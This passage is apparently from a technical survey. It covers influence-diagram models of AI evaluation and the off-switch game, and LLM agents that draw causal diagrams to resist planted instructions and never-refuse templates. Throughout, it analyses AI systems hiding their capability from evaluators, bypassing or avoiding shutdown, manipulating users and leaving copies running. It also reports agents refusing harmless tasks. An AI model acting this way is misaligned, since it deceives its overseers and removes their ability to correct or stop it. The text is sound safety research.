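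The number of steps can also matter. A human who suspected the AI of always reporting low would still deploy it, because deployment has an expected value of 0.4. But if the probability of high capability were 0.2, the expected value would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the AI would expect a trusting human to deploy it and a suspicious one to refuse.

The printed formula for the best response also has a mistake that affects agents who are unsure which diagram is correct. It weights each diagram by the agent's prior probability but leaves out how likely the agent's observation is under that diagram. Suppose the AI considers the two tests equally likely, and a certain phrase appears in 90% of honesty tests but only 10% of capability tests. An AI that sees the phrase should raise the probability of an honesty test to 0.9 and report honestly. Under the printed formula, the probability stays at 0.5 and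 the AI has no preference between the two reports. The mistake has no effect in the original game, because the AI there is certain which test it is taking.

### Networks of influence diagrams

An older formalism assigns probabilities to the models another agent might be using. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014, originally 2008), Gal and Pfeffer connect several multi-agent influence diagrams, which they call blocks. Inside a block, a chance node called a Mod node represents one agent's belief about which block another agent uses to make a particular decision. An agent that uses a block either works out its best response in that block or follows a fixed rule.

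In the main example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams. Alice can tell a runner to try to steal a base. Bob can order a pitch-out, which raises the chance of catching the runner from 60% to 80% but has a drawback. They decide at the same time. Experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to order the pitch-out. Each manager believes that the other will follow the experts with probability 0.7 and play a best response with probability 0.3. In fact, both play a best response.

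The network has three blocks. The top-level block describes the real game. In the second block Alice always steals, and in the third Bob always orders a pitch-out. The Mod node for Bob's belief about Alice assigns probability 0.7 to the block in which she always steals and 0.3 to the top-level block. Alice's belief about Bob has the same form.

The equilibrium that Gal and Pfeffer report does not follow from the payoffs they print, but those payoffs still illustrate the method. If Alice's team is leading, Bob's expected payoffs are:

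| | Alice steals | Alice does not steal |
|---|---|---|
| Bob orders a pitch-out | 26 | −10 |
| Bob does not | 4 | 0 |

Alice's payoffs are the negatives of these, so she does better by not stealing, whatever Bob does. If Bob were certain that she was choosing her best response, he would not order a pitch-out. But he assigns probability 0.7 to a steal, so he expects 0.7 · 26 − 0.3 · 10 = 15.2 with the pitch-out and 0.7 · 4 = 2.8 without it. He orders the pitch-out, Alice does not steal, and he loses 10. As in the evaluation game, a mistaken belief about the other agent leads to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the real game.

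A Mod node can also describe an agent's own decision. Gal and Pfeffer use this to distinguish an agent's best response from the strategy it actually plays. In one of their examples, a company's executives know that placing an advertisement will make them overconfident about sales.

The same device works for the evaluation game. Suppose that with probability 0.9 the AI decides using the capability-test block, where it always reports low, and with probability 0.1 it understands the real test. Its best response in the real test is to be honest. Under the strategy it actually plays, it hides high capability 90% of the time, so the human refuses deployment in 0.1 · 0.9 = 9% of evaluations.

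Networks of influence diagrams do not require a common prior, although Foxabbott and colleagues write that they assume one. Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop this assumption in an example where Bob is certain that a runner is slow and thinks Alice probably believes the runner is fast. Foxabbott and colleagues' newer formalism gives a more direct account of beliefs about beliefs, and its method of repeated best response does not require an equilibrium.

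### The modeler's own doubt

Both formalisms describe the agents' uncertainty more fully than the modeler's. An incomplete-information influence diagram has exactly one correct member, the "ground truth" S\*. Foxabbott and colleagues note in a footnote that S\* can also be read as an outside modeler's beliefs. On that reading, the prediction that the human will refuse to deploy a dishonest AI is only as reliable as the modeler's belief that the human can see the AI's capability.

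A modeler who doubts this can build one version for each candidate and give each version a weight. Let w be the probability that the test is really the honesty test, and suppose that otherwise the AI is right about it. The AI always reports low in both versions, so its reports cannot tell the modeler which is correct. But the human deploys an AI that is hiding high capability only in the second version. The probability that an evaluation ends this way is

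0.1 · (1 − w).

With w = 0.9, this is 1%. A modeler who took the honesty test for granted would put it at zero.

In a network of influence diagrams, Mod nodes can represent the modeler's doubt about which model an agent uses, as in the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Gal and Pfeffer count it as an advantage that no agent in the network has to know the truth. In the baseball game, for example, neither manager knows how the other will decide. But someone still has to draw the top-level block, and Mod nodes do not cover doubt about its arrows. For that, the modeler still needs candidate graphs or a switch like the one for the recommender.

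The causal Bayesian game of Vonk and colleagues also requires all players to agree on a set of candidate graphs. None of these methods helps if the AI interprets the test in a way the modeler has not thought of.

### The cost of describing beliefs

The evaluation game stays small because the AI believes that everyone shares its view. In general, beliefs about beliefs multiply quickly. If an agent considers three possible diagrams, three beliefs the other agent might hold for each diagram, and three more possibilities for each of those beliefs, the modeler has to describe 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 cases. Milch and Koller kept the common prior partly because they saw no obvious way to handle an infinite hierarchy of such beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* develops interactive POMDPs for longer interactions, where agents must also update their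 beliefs about each other over time.

Gal and Pfeffer show that a network of influence diagrams never has to be much larger than the equivalent Bayesian game, the usual alternative, and can be exponentially smaller. A Bayesian game assigns each agent a "type" that combines everything it knows and believes. For each type, the modeler has to specify a joint distribution over the types of all the other agents. A smaller network needs fewer inputs, but they are no easier to measure.

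Repeated play can sometimes supply the probabilities. Gal and Pfeffer built a program for rock-paper-scissors that learned during each match whether its opponent was following a simple pattern or trying to outguess it. They report that it beat each of the top ten programs from an earlier competition over 10 matches of 3,000 rounds. However, they had limited how much history the other programs could use and had switched off a defensive strategy in the competition's winner. The game also suits this method because it has only three moves. If a player expects rock, the best response is paper, the response to that is scissors, and the next response is rock again, so deeper reasoning adds no new strategies.

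An evaluator usually has far fewer rounds, and behaviour may not reveal what an AI believes. A highly capable AI may report low capability because it misreads the test, but an AI that understands the test and does not want the human to deploy it would do the same. If their capability were low, the mistaken AI would report it truthfully, while the reluctant one would claim high capability so that the human would refuse to deploy it. An evaluator who tests only highly capable AIs therefore could not tell from their reports which explanation is right.

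How much an evaluator needs to know about the AI's beliefs depends on what the evaluator can see. In the honesty test, the evaluator can compare the report with the AI's capability, so the best decision is the same whatever the AI believes, and the beliefs matter only for predicting or explaining the report. In the capability test, the evaluator sees only the report, so the AI's beliefs can change the best decision. If the probability of high capability were 0.2, deploying the AI after a low report would be right if the AI was honest and wrong if it always reported low.

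## The off switch: a safety theorem under changed assumptions

Whether an AI lets people switch it off also depends on what each side knows. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that an AI has a reason to keep its off switch working if it wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The proof is short, so it is easy to change its assumptions one at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

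In the game, the AI can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off. The action is worth U_a to the human, and switching the AI off is worth 0. The human knows U_a, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI's utility is the same as the human's.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U_a is positive. Let g be the expected gain from the cases where the action helps, and h the expected harm from the cases where it hurts:

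g = P(U_a > 0) · E[U_a | U_a > 0]

h = P(U_a < 0) · E[−U_a | U_a < 0].

Acting at once earns g − h and switching off earns 0. Waiting earns g, because the human stops every harmful action. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is therefore

g − max(g − h, 0) = min(g, h).

The benefit of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action might help and might hurt. Suppose an assistant is considering rebooking a user's flight, which is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Then g = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and h = 0.2 × 20 = 4, so acting at once has an expected value of g − h = 4, while waiting has an expected value of g = 8. If the AI is certain whether the action helps, waiting for a rational human makes no difference to the expected value.

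In the diagram, U_a has an arrow to the human's reply but no information link to the AI's decision. The theorem's case for deference depends on the arrow to the reply. If the human allowed the action with a fixed probability p regardless of its value, waiting would earn p(g − h), which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A cautious modeler therefore leaves this arrow out until somebody has checked that U_a influences the reply.

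The game also takes for granted that the AI pursues the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes achieving this as a difficult open problem. (An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown.)

### When the AI sees something the human does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy code or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns:

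| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. Running the code earns an average of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human allows it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human replies as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. So an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human still bypasses the off switch half the time.

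Deference returns if the AI's observation O_A carries no information about the situation S beyond what the human's observation O_H already contains:

O_A ⊥ S | O_H.

If the AI's observation adds nothing to the human's, there is a best pair of policies in which the AI always waits, even if the human doesn't know the full situation. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's, the AI never needs to ask. The first condition holds if O_H d-separates O_A from S in the graph. Adding an arrow from the situation to the AI's observation can remove the guarantee that waiting is optimal.

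Whether the AI then acts alone depends on the payoffs. If legacy code lost 1 on version 1.0 and gained 1 on version 2.0, knowing the version would be enough to decide whether to run the code. An AI that always waited would earn 3/2, the most that even a fully informed player could get.

It might seem that the AI would defer more if the human learned more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

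| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version. Their best policy is for the AI to wait every time and the human to allow only version 2.0, for a payoff of 6/6 = 1. If the human sees the full version, the AI does better to run code A without asking and wait only with code B. The human can then infer from a request that the code is B, and so refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the others. The code runs in every case except the one that loses 5, for a payoff of 8/6. If the AI still waited every time, the human could not tell A from B, and the payoff would be only 7/6.

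Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows less may defer less. A small example shows how:

| | Risky code | Doubtful code | Safe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

An AI that can tell all three types apart asks about risky and doubtful code and runs safe code without asking. If it can no longer distinguish doubtful code from safe code, running the code without asking earns a total of −1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 6 over the four relevant combinations, while asking earns 1 + 3 = 4. The AI therefore stops asking about doubtful code.

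Communication solves the problem if the AI can report everything it sees. In the original game, it could name the type of code and wait. The human would then choose correctly every time, for a payoff of 2. But a limited channel can make the AI wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message turns an AI that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

These reversals also occur when the human ignores what the AI's requests reveal, and giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff.

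Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, so an AI that bypasses the switch only to maximise the human's payoff may still fail to serve the human. By acting alone, it also gives the human no chance to catch the omission.

### A sign error in the AI's picture of human values

The theorem also assumes that the AI's beliefs about human values are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when those beliefs contain a programming mistake. The off-switch game is based on a broader framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI learns a person's values while trying to serve them.

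In Carey's example, a parameter θ describes the human's values and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows θ and tells the AI what to do. In one AI out of ten, a sign error has turned the formula into 2 + 52θ, so this AI values the risky action at 2 or 54.

The faulty AI has the right probabilities for θ and learns from the human's orders. But by its formula the risky action is better for both values of θ, so no order can change its choice. The human's expected payoff is at best

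0.5 · 2 + 0.45 · 1 + 0.05 · (−50) = −1.05.

Letting the human order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty AI can choose whether to comply and has no incentive to. Carey then considers an AI hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. A working AI yields a payoff of 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected payoff is 0.9.

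This protection fails if the AI can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown order is unavailable. The faulty AI takes that route, and the expected payoff is negative again. Carey also tried giving the AI as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. The AI then accepted shutdown if avoiding the button slightly reduced its reward, and avoided the button if doing so slightly increased it.

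The AI that misread its evaluation had the wrong arrows in its subjective diagram. Carey's faulty AI has the right nodes and arrows but one wrong equation, so comparing its graph with the correct one would not reveal the fault.

Adam Gleave replies in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is a fair defence of CIRL as a way to learn values, but a weaker one of relying on it for shutdown, because people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong.

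### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong reply with probability e, however much is at stake. Waiting then earns g(1 − e) − h·e, because the human blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. The AI prefers to wait only if

e < min(g, h) / (g + h).

The assistant with the flight should wait if the user errs less than a third of the time. If it learns more and lowers the probability of harm from 20% to 1%, then g = 9.9 and h = 0.2, and the limit on the user's error rate falls to 2%. The AI becomes less willing to defer as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

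*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a more general version in which the human's error rate can differ between good and bad actions. The printed theorem has a term for the harmful actions that the human stops, where it should have one for those the human allows. The proof has the correct term.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability of allowing the action is

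π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the AI's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · P(the human overrules the AI's best guess).

The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how closely the human's replies track the value of the action. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not.

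The paper's formula for an AI that knows U_a exactly has its two cases swapped. As printed, it implies that waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The corrected formula supports the paper's conclusion that such an AI should wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

Designers cannot solve this by making the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the AI's incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise states that deference needs both calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

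### The price of asking

So far, asking has had no downside. If each question lowers the human's utility by c, through lost time and attention, an AI with a rational human should ask only if c is less than min(g, h). For the flight, this limit is 4 at first and 0.2 once the AI is more confident. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug. A robot that maximises its owner's utility will therefore sometimes act without asking.

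Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the AI can take one action worth −1 or another worth 1. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI now knows that this action is bad, but it could still propose the other one, so staying on is better than obeying. They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown.

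Each repair can make another assumption harder to satisfy. People make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so it helps to ask them about one small step at a time, but this requires more questions and increases the burden of asking. Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how their AIs fail: they typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. Carey's faulty AI does carry it out, so this reassurance depends on the AI's beliefs about values being roughly right.

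*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether such systems still defer when several of them interact. If each expects a rival to act without consulting anyone, waiting for approval may mean losing to that rival.

### Which changes alter the graph

| Changed assumption | Change to the diagram | When the AI still has reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The human's reply does not depend on U_a | An arrow disappears | Never, except to break a tie |
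| The AI sees something the human doesn't | A new node with an information link to the AI | Depends on the payoffs |
| The AI can avoid the button | A new arrow from an earlier decision to whether the button works | Depends on what the AI believes about human values |
| Asking has a cost | A new arrow from the AI's decision to the utility | If c < min(g, h) |
| The game has several rounds | New decisions and utilities | Depends on what later actions could earn |
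| The AI's reward function has a sign error | None, but one equation in the AI's subjective diagram is wrong | Only if the AI still thinks the human may be right to stop it |
| The human errs with a probability e below one half | None, only different probabilities | If e < min(g, h) / (g + h) |

The last two rows keep every arrow, so a correct graph does not guarantee deference, just as it did not for the shutdown button and its receiver. It can only rule deference out, as in the first row. The first and last rows coincide when e is one half, because the human's reply is then a coin toss and the arrow from U_a disappears.

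### Three conditions to check

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, do not derive safe shutdown from assumptions about the AI's goals and beliefs. They state conditions on how the AI and the human behave, and prove that these are enough. Their diagram contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is the AI's earlier behaviour, which may influence the human's request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. D₂ is the AI's response, and S = 0 means that the AI and any other agents it has created have really shut down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. In the example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might persuade a user not to leave, or open a new window after the user closes the first.

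The three conditions are:

- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down whenever the human requests it, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation than shutting down, given what the human knows.
- **Caution:** shutting down is not harmful in expectation, E[U if S is set to 0] ≥ 0.

Without caution, an AI could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never dare to switch it off, and its obedience would then be worthless.

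The proof considers each situation the human might observe. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the human requests shutdown and the AI complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. Either way, the human does at least as well as with shutdown, so

E[U] ≥ E[U if S is set to 0] ≥ 0.

This argument does not depend on why the AI obeys. Carey's faulty AI violates the obedience condition when it decides whether to comply, but satisfies it when shutdown is hard-coded and the AI cannot avoid the button.

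The three conditions are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that runs legacy code without asking is disobedient, because a refusal would have no effect, yet it earns 7/4. An AI that always waits meets all three conditions and so has the guarantee, but it earns 1, which is 3/4 less.

Obedience also protects people whose values change. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out from the reply what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user asked. It shuts down whenever it should, given the user's present values. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's expected utility for the user would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to doing at least as well as shutdown after every change in the human's values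 and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

The conditions assume less about arrows than the off-switch theorem does. Carey and Everitt define their models without cycles and with independent random inputs, but the short proof above does not use the independence, so a hidden common cause would not invalidate it. Nor does it rely on any missing arrow. It does rely on the nodes standing for the right things:

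- S has to cover every agent the AI has created. If the modeler forgets a copy running on another server, the AI can pass the obedience check while the copy carries on.
- The information links into H have to match what the human really knows. Otherwise, the modeler may check vigilance for a better-informed person than the one holding the switch.
- U has to include the effects of shutdown itself, which can be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network.

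*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses the last point by defining the required behaviour relative to stated circumstances.

Checking the conditions is also hard. Engineers can test obedience by requesting shutdown in many situations, but no finite number of tests can show that the AI obeys with probability exactly 1. Vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this utility could simply build an AI to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits and penalising actions with large or irreversible effects, but do not show that these are close enough.

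### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an AI five separate objectives in order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The AI maximises a weighted sum

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with gaps between the weights that are meant to stop lower objectives from outweighing higher ones. U₁ is 1 if the AI waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. In the File Deletion Game, the task payoff lies between −5 and 5, so with a large enough α₁ the AI waits even when the code is legacy code. It then earns 1, or 2 if it can tell the human which type of code it has.

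This removes several assumptions of the off-switch theorem. The AI no longer needs to be uncertain about human values, and it waits regardless of how information is divided or how often the human errs. A sign error in the task objective would not stop it from waiting, as long as that objective stays within its bounds, but a sign error in U₁ would make it avoid waiting. Nayebi proves that if the AI learns its objectives imperfectly, the probability of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

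An agent that waits does not necessarily benefit the human, so Nayebi still assumes vigilance and caution to show that the human does not lose on average. For several rounds, the guarantee of benefit, as printed, also requires the worst expected task payoff to be at least as high as the largest possible one. This can hold only if every round earns the maximum, and even then the bound leaves no room for error, so the guarantee offers no practical assurance.

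The multi-round version also assumes that every agent the AI creates inherits all five objectives, but an attacker could change them in a copy. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety requirements, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

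## A language model agent that draws and revises its own diagram

In the earlier cases, a person drew the diagram and used it to reason about an AI system. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw an influence diagram of its own task, consult it before each action and revise it as it works. They aim to improve the safety of agents that operate phones and run code. But the agent has to work out the nodes and arrows itself, often from a short instruction.

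### Deciding whether to run a script

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to run a Python script that manages user accounts. The model first receives the instruction and a list of the actions open to the agent. It builds the diagram by calling functions that add a node or an arrow, each with a description in plain English, and it labels every utility node "helpful" or "safety". For the script, it produced this diagram:

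| Node | Type | Arrows out of it |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Chance | To "reject the task" |
| Execute the code | Decision | To both utilities |
| Reject the task | Decision | To "unauthorised user creation" |
| Successful execution | Utility (helpful) | None |
| Unauthorised user creation | Utility (safety) | None |

The agent then reads the diagram as text in its prompt. Before each action, it must find the node that matches the current stage of the task, consider which actions would help, and explain the harms listed in the diagram. It can then run code, write code, reject the task or declare it finished. After the action, the model looks at the result and may add nodes and arrows or rewrite their descriptions. Its instructions are to leave the diagram unchanged if the latest observation contains no explicit sign of risk.

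The diagram has several faults as a formal influence diagram. Executing and rejecting are two options of a single decision, but the model drew them as separate decisions, so the diagram allows the agent to do both. The diagram also has no information link from the instruction to the decision to execute, and no node for what the code does or for whether the user is allowed to create accounts.

If we merge the two decisions and draw an information link from the instruction to the merged decision, the only path from the instruction to either utility still runs through that decision. The instruction therefore has no value of information, and the test rules out a response incentive on it. Taken literally, the diagram implies that the agent could decide just as well without reading the request. Adding a chance node for the code's contents, with arrows to the instruction and to unauthorised user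 creation, would fix this.

The agent does not run such tests, so these faults may not affect what it does. It can tell from the words "unauthorised user creation" that it should check the code. The diagram seems to work more like an organised list of possible consequences than a model for calculating the best action. It has no probabilities or payoffs, so the agent has to use its own judgement to weigh success against harm.

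### What the experiments found

Hahm and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. MobileSafetyBench covers tasks on a phone, RedCode-Exec covers risky code, and AgentHarm covers harmful requests to agents with various tools. To measure the effect of revision, they ran a GPT-4o agent with and without it:

| Benchmark | Refusals without revision | Refusals with revision | Other measure, without and with revision |
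|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 37.1% | 80.0% | Goals achieved: 48.6%, 60.0% |
| RedCode-Exec | 46.4% | 46.9% | Successful attacks: 42.3%, 41.8% |
| AgentHarm | 85.2% | 86.9% | Performance score: 0.719, 0.729 |

Revision made a large difference only on the phone tasks. Some risks in those tasks appear while the agent is working, whereas in the other two benchmarks the instruction usually contains the risk from the start. The agent also achieved more of its goals on the phone tasks, so revision did not simply make it refuse everything.

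A second set of experiments compared the method with a prompt that tells the agent to note possible dangers before acting but gives it no diagram. In ten phone tasks, an attacker had planted instructions in a message or post. In another test, the researchers took 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and added a template that ordered the agent never to refuse.

| Model | Planted instructions resisted, safety prompt | Planted instructions resisted, diagram | Refusals despite the template, safety prompt | Refusals despite the template, diagram |
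|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 51.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 51.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The diagram helped GPT-4o and Claude substantially and the other two models very little. In one successful case, the user asked the agent only to check the latest post. The diagram connected checking the post directly to completing the task, so the agent stopped there and ignored the instructions in the post. All four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

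The method roughly triples the cost of each action. It also led the agent to refuse some harmless tasks in AgentHarm, such as buying distilled water on the dark web, that resemble the benchmark's harmful ones. AgentHarm counts these refusals as failures, but Hahm and colleagues regard them as consistent with safe AI principles.

These results are good evidence that the whole procedure can make some agents safer. They are weaker evidence about the diagram itself, because the method's prompt also instructs the agent to explain harmful consequences at every step, in more detail than the safety prompt does. And the benchmarks score only actions, so an agent that refuses a harmful task gets full credit even if its diagram is wrong.

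### How well language models choose arrows

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight language models, for every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs, whether the first directly causes the second. The models proposed far too many arrows, wrongly answering yes for 40.0% of pairs where the influence is only indirect, 36.0% of pairs where the arrow points the other way, and 28.2% of all other pairs without an arrow. For indirect and reversed pairs, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 in over 80% of their wrong answers. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because a published graph reflects its makers' choices about how much detail to include.

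The models also missed many arrows, finding on average between 43% and 83% of the true ones, depending on the graph and the size of the models.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) combined the answers of three commercial models on 26 networks. The models found about 60% of the true arrows and pointed 96% of those the right way. Statistical algorithms with 10,000 records found 80% but pointed only 77% of those the right way. The models were told to list only arrows they thought more likely than not, which may have lowered the number of true arrows they found. Of the false arrows, 31% stood for indirect effects, 30% joined variables with a common cause, and 7% were reversed.

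The two studies measure different things, so their results on reversed arrows only seem to disagree. Kumar and colleagues' 36.0% is a share of the pairs where a reversal was possible, and such pairs are rare. Reversals make up only about 1.5% of all false arrows in their data.

For the control test, the type of error matters more than the total number of errors. Suppose the true structure is A → B → C and the model adds A → C. A already affected C through B, so every variable keeps the same causes and effects, counting indirect ones, and the test gives the same answers. Other extra arrows can cause false alarms, but only a missing or reversed arrow can hide a real incentive, so the missing 40% is more worrying for safety than most of the extra arrows.

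Performance on familiar graphs can also be misleading. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 could reproduce every arrow of Asia, a popular test graph, from its name and a list of its variables. The paper scores graphs by F1, which is high only if most proposed arrows are right and most true arrows are included. A method based on language models scored 0.93 on Asia but only about 0.55 on a newer graph of Alzheimer's disease and 0.05 on a COVID-19 graph with 63 variables. Most of these tests used older models.

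Models do better when a text describes the situation. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 extracted graphs from clean descriptions with an F1 above 0.85, though smaller models did much worse. For an agent that can read the script, drawing the diagram is perhaps more like this task than like guessing the causes of a disease from variable names.

Kumar and colleagues supplied the variables, as did Kitson and Constantinou, so the models only had to choose the arrows. An agent that draws its own diagram also has to choose the nodes, and the script example shows how easily it can omit an important one.

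### Whether the agent uses the arrows

If an agent ignores the arrows in its diagram, wrong arrows do no harm, but correct ones don't help either. *Learning to Deny* (2026) gave multimodal models a causal graph to help them judge whether an action was really taking place in a scene. Shuffling the graph's arrows made little difference to models without extra training.

Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, which tested models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The graphs describe what each player knows about the cards, so they are not influence diagrams. A strong model played about equally well with a correct graph, a false one or none. A weaker model relied on the graph in the hardest situation, where it made the right move 80% of the time with a correct graph, 10% with none and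 4% with a false one.

In another experiment with ten trials per condition, Llama 70B made the right move in all ten trials with a correct graph, six with no graph and four with a misleading graph. The paper reports the drop from six to four as statistically significant (p = 0.011), but that value fits the comparison between ten and four. For six and four, the same statistical test gives p ≈ 0.66, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

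The strong model did benefit when it had to pick from a shortlist of moves that a program calculated from the graph. Its success rate in the hardest situation rose from 20% to 100%. A designer could use influence diagrams the same way, with a program that runs the path tests and blocks actions that fail them. This would prevent the agent from ignoring a correct warning, but also from using common sense to override a block caused by a wrong arrow.

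Hahm and colleagues also had the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini draw the diagrams for the GPT-4o agent. Refusal rates stayed at 80% on the phone tasks and 47% on risky code, and fell from 87% to 80% on AgentHarm. Either the smaller model draws diagrams nearly as good, or the details of the diagram have little influence on the agent. Giving the agent diagrams with shuffled arrows would help show which explanation is right.

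### What revision can repair

Revision works well when a warning arrives before the harm. In one phone task, the user tells the agent to follow a suggestion that Brian made in a text message. In its first diagram, the model treats this as harmless. When the agent opens the conversation, it finds that Brian is planning a theft. The model then adds to the diagram the legal risk of following advice such as searching for ways to unlock a door, and the agent refuses.

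Rare harms may give no such warning. Suppose a clean-up script deletes a needed backup once in every 1,000 runs, and the first diagram has no node for backups. The chance of 100 runs without a deletion is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the model will probably have no evidence that the diagram needs revising. By the time that evidence appears, the backup is already gone. The revision may also not carry over to later tasks, because the method draws a new diagram for each one. Hahm and colleagues suggest reusing diagrams from similar tasks, but mainly to save money.

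Attackers can also exploit the revision process. Hahm and colleagues observed that Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to planted instructions. The revision functions can add nodes and arrows or rewrite their descriptions, but cannot delete them, so a false node stays until the task ends, although the model can reword it. This restriction also prevents an attacker from getting a safety node removed.

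One protection is to separate proposing a change from accepting it. *AgentCBO* (2026), a system that chooses experiments when the causal graph is unknown, uses language models to propose new graphs and a separate "Commit Gate" to decide whether a proposal replaces the current one.

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, go further and would not let language models supply any arrows. An arrow from a model may come from the data, the model's training text, the wording of the prompt or invention, and it is hard to tell which once the arrow is in the graph. They would let agents prepare data and explain methods, but leave the arrows to formal algorithms and human experts. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) defends a similar limit. An agent in the middle of a phone task usually has no dataset or expert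 to consult, but it could record which arrows are guesses and ask the user before doing anything whose safety depends on a guess.

An agent can also test an arrow instead of waiting for evidence. In *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw a causal graph of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. To test the arrow from trees to wood, they placed trees around the player in a separate copy of the game, had the player chop one and checked whether the amount of wood changed. The full method scored 18.9%, compared with 14.9% without a graph and 14.7% with an uncorrected graph, so the graph helped only after testing.

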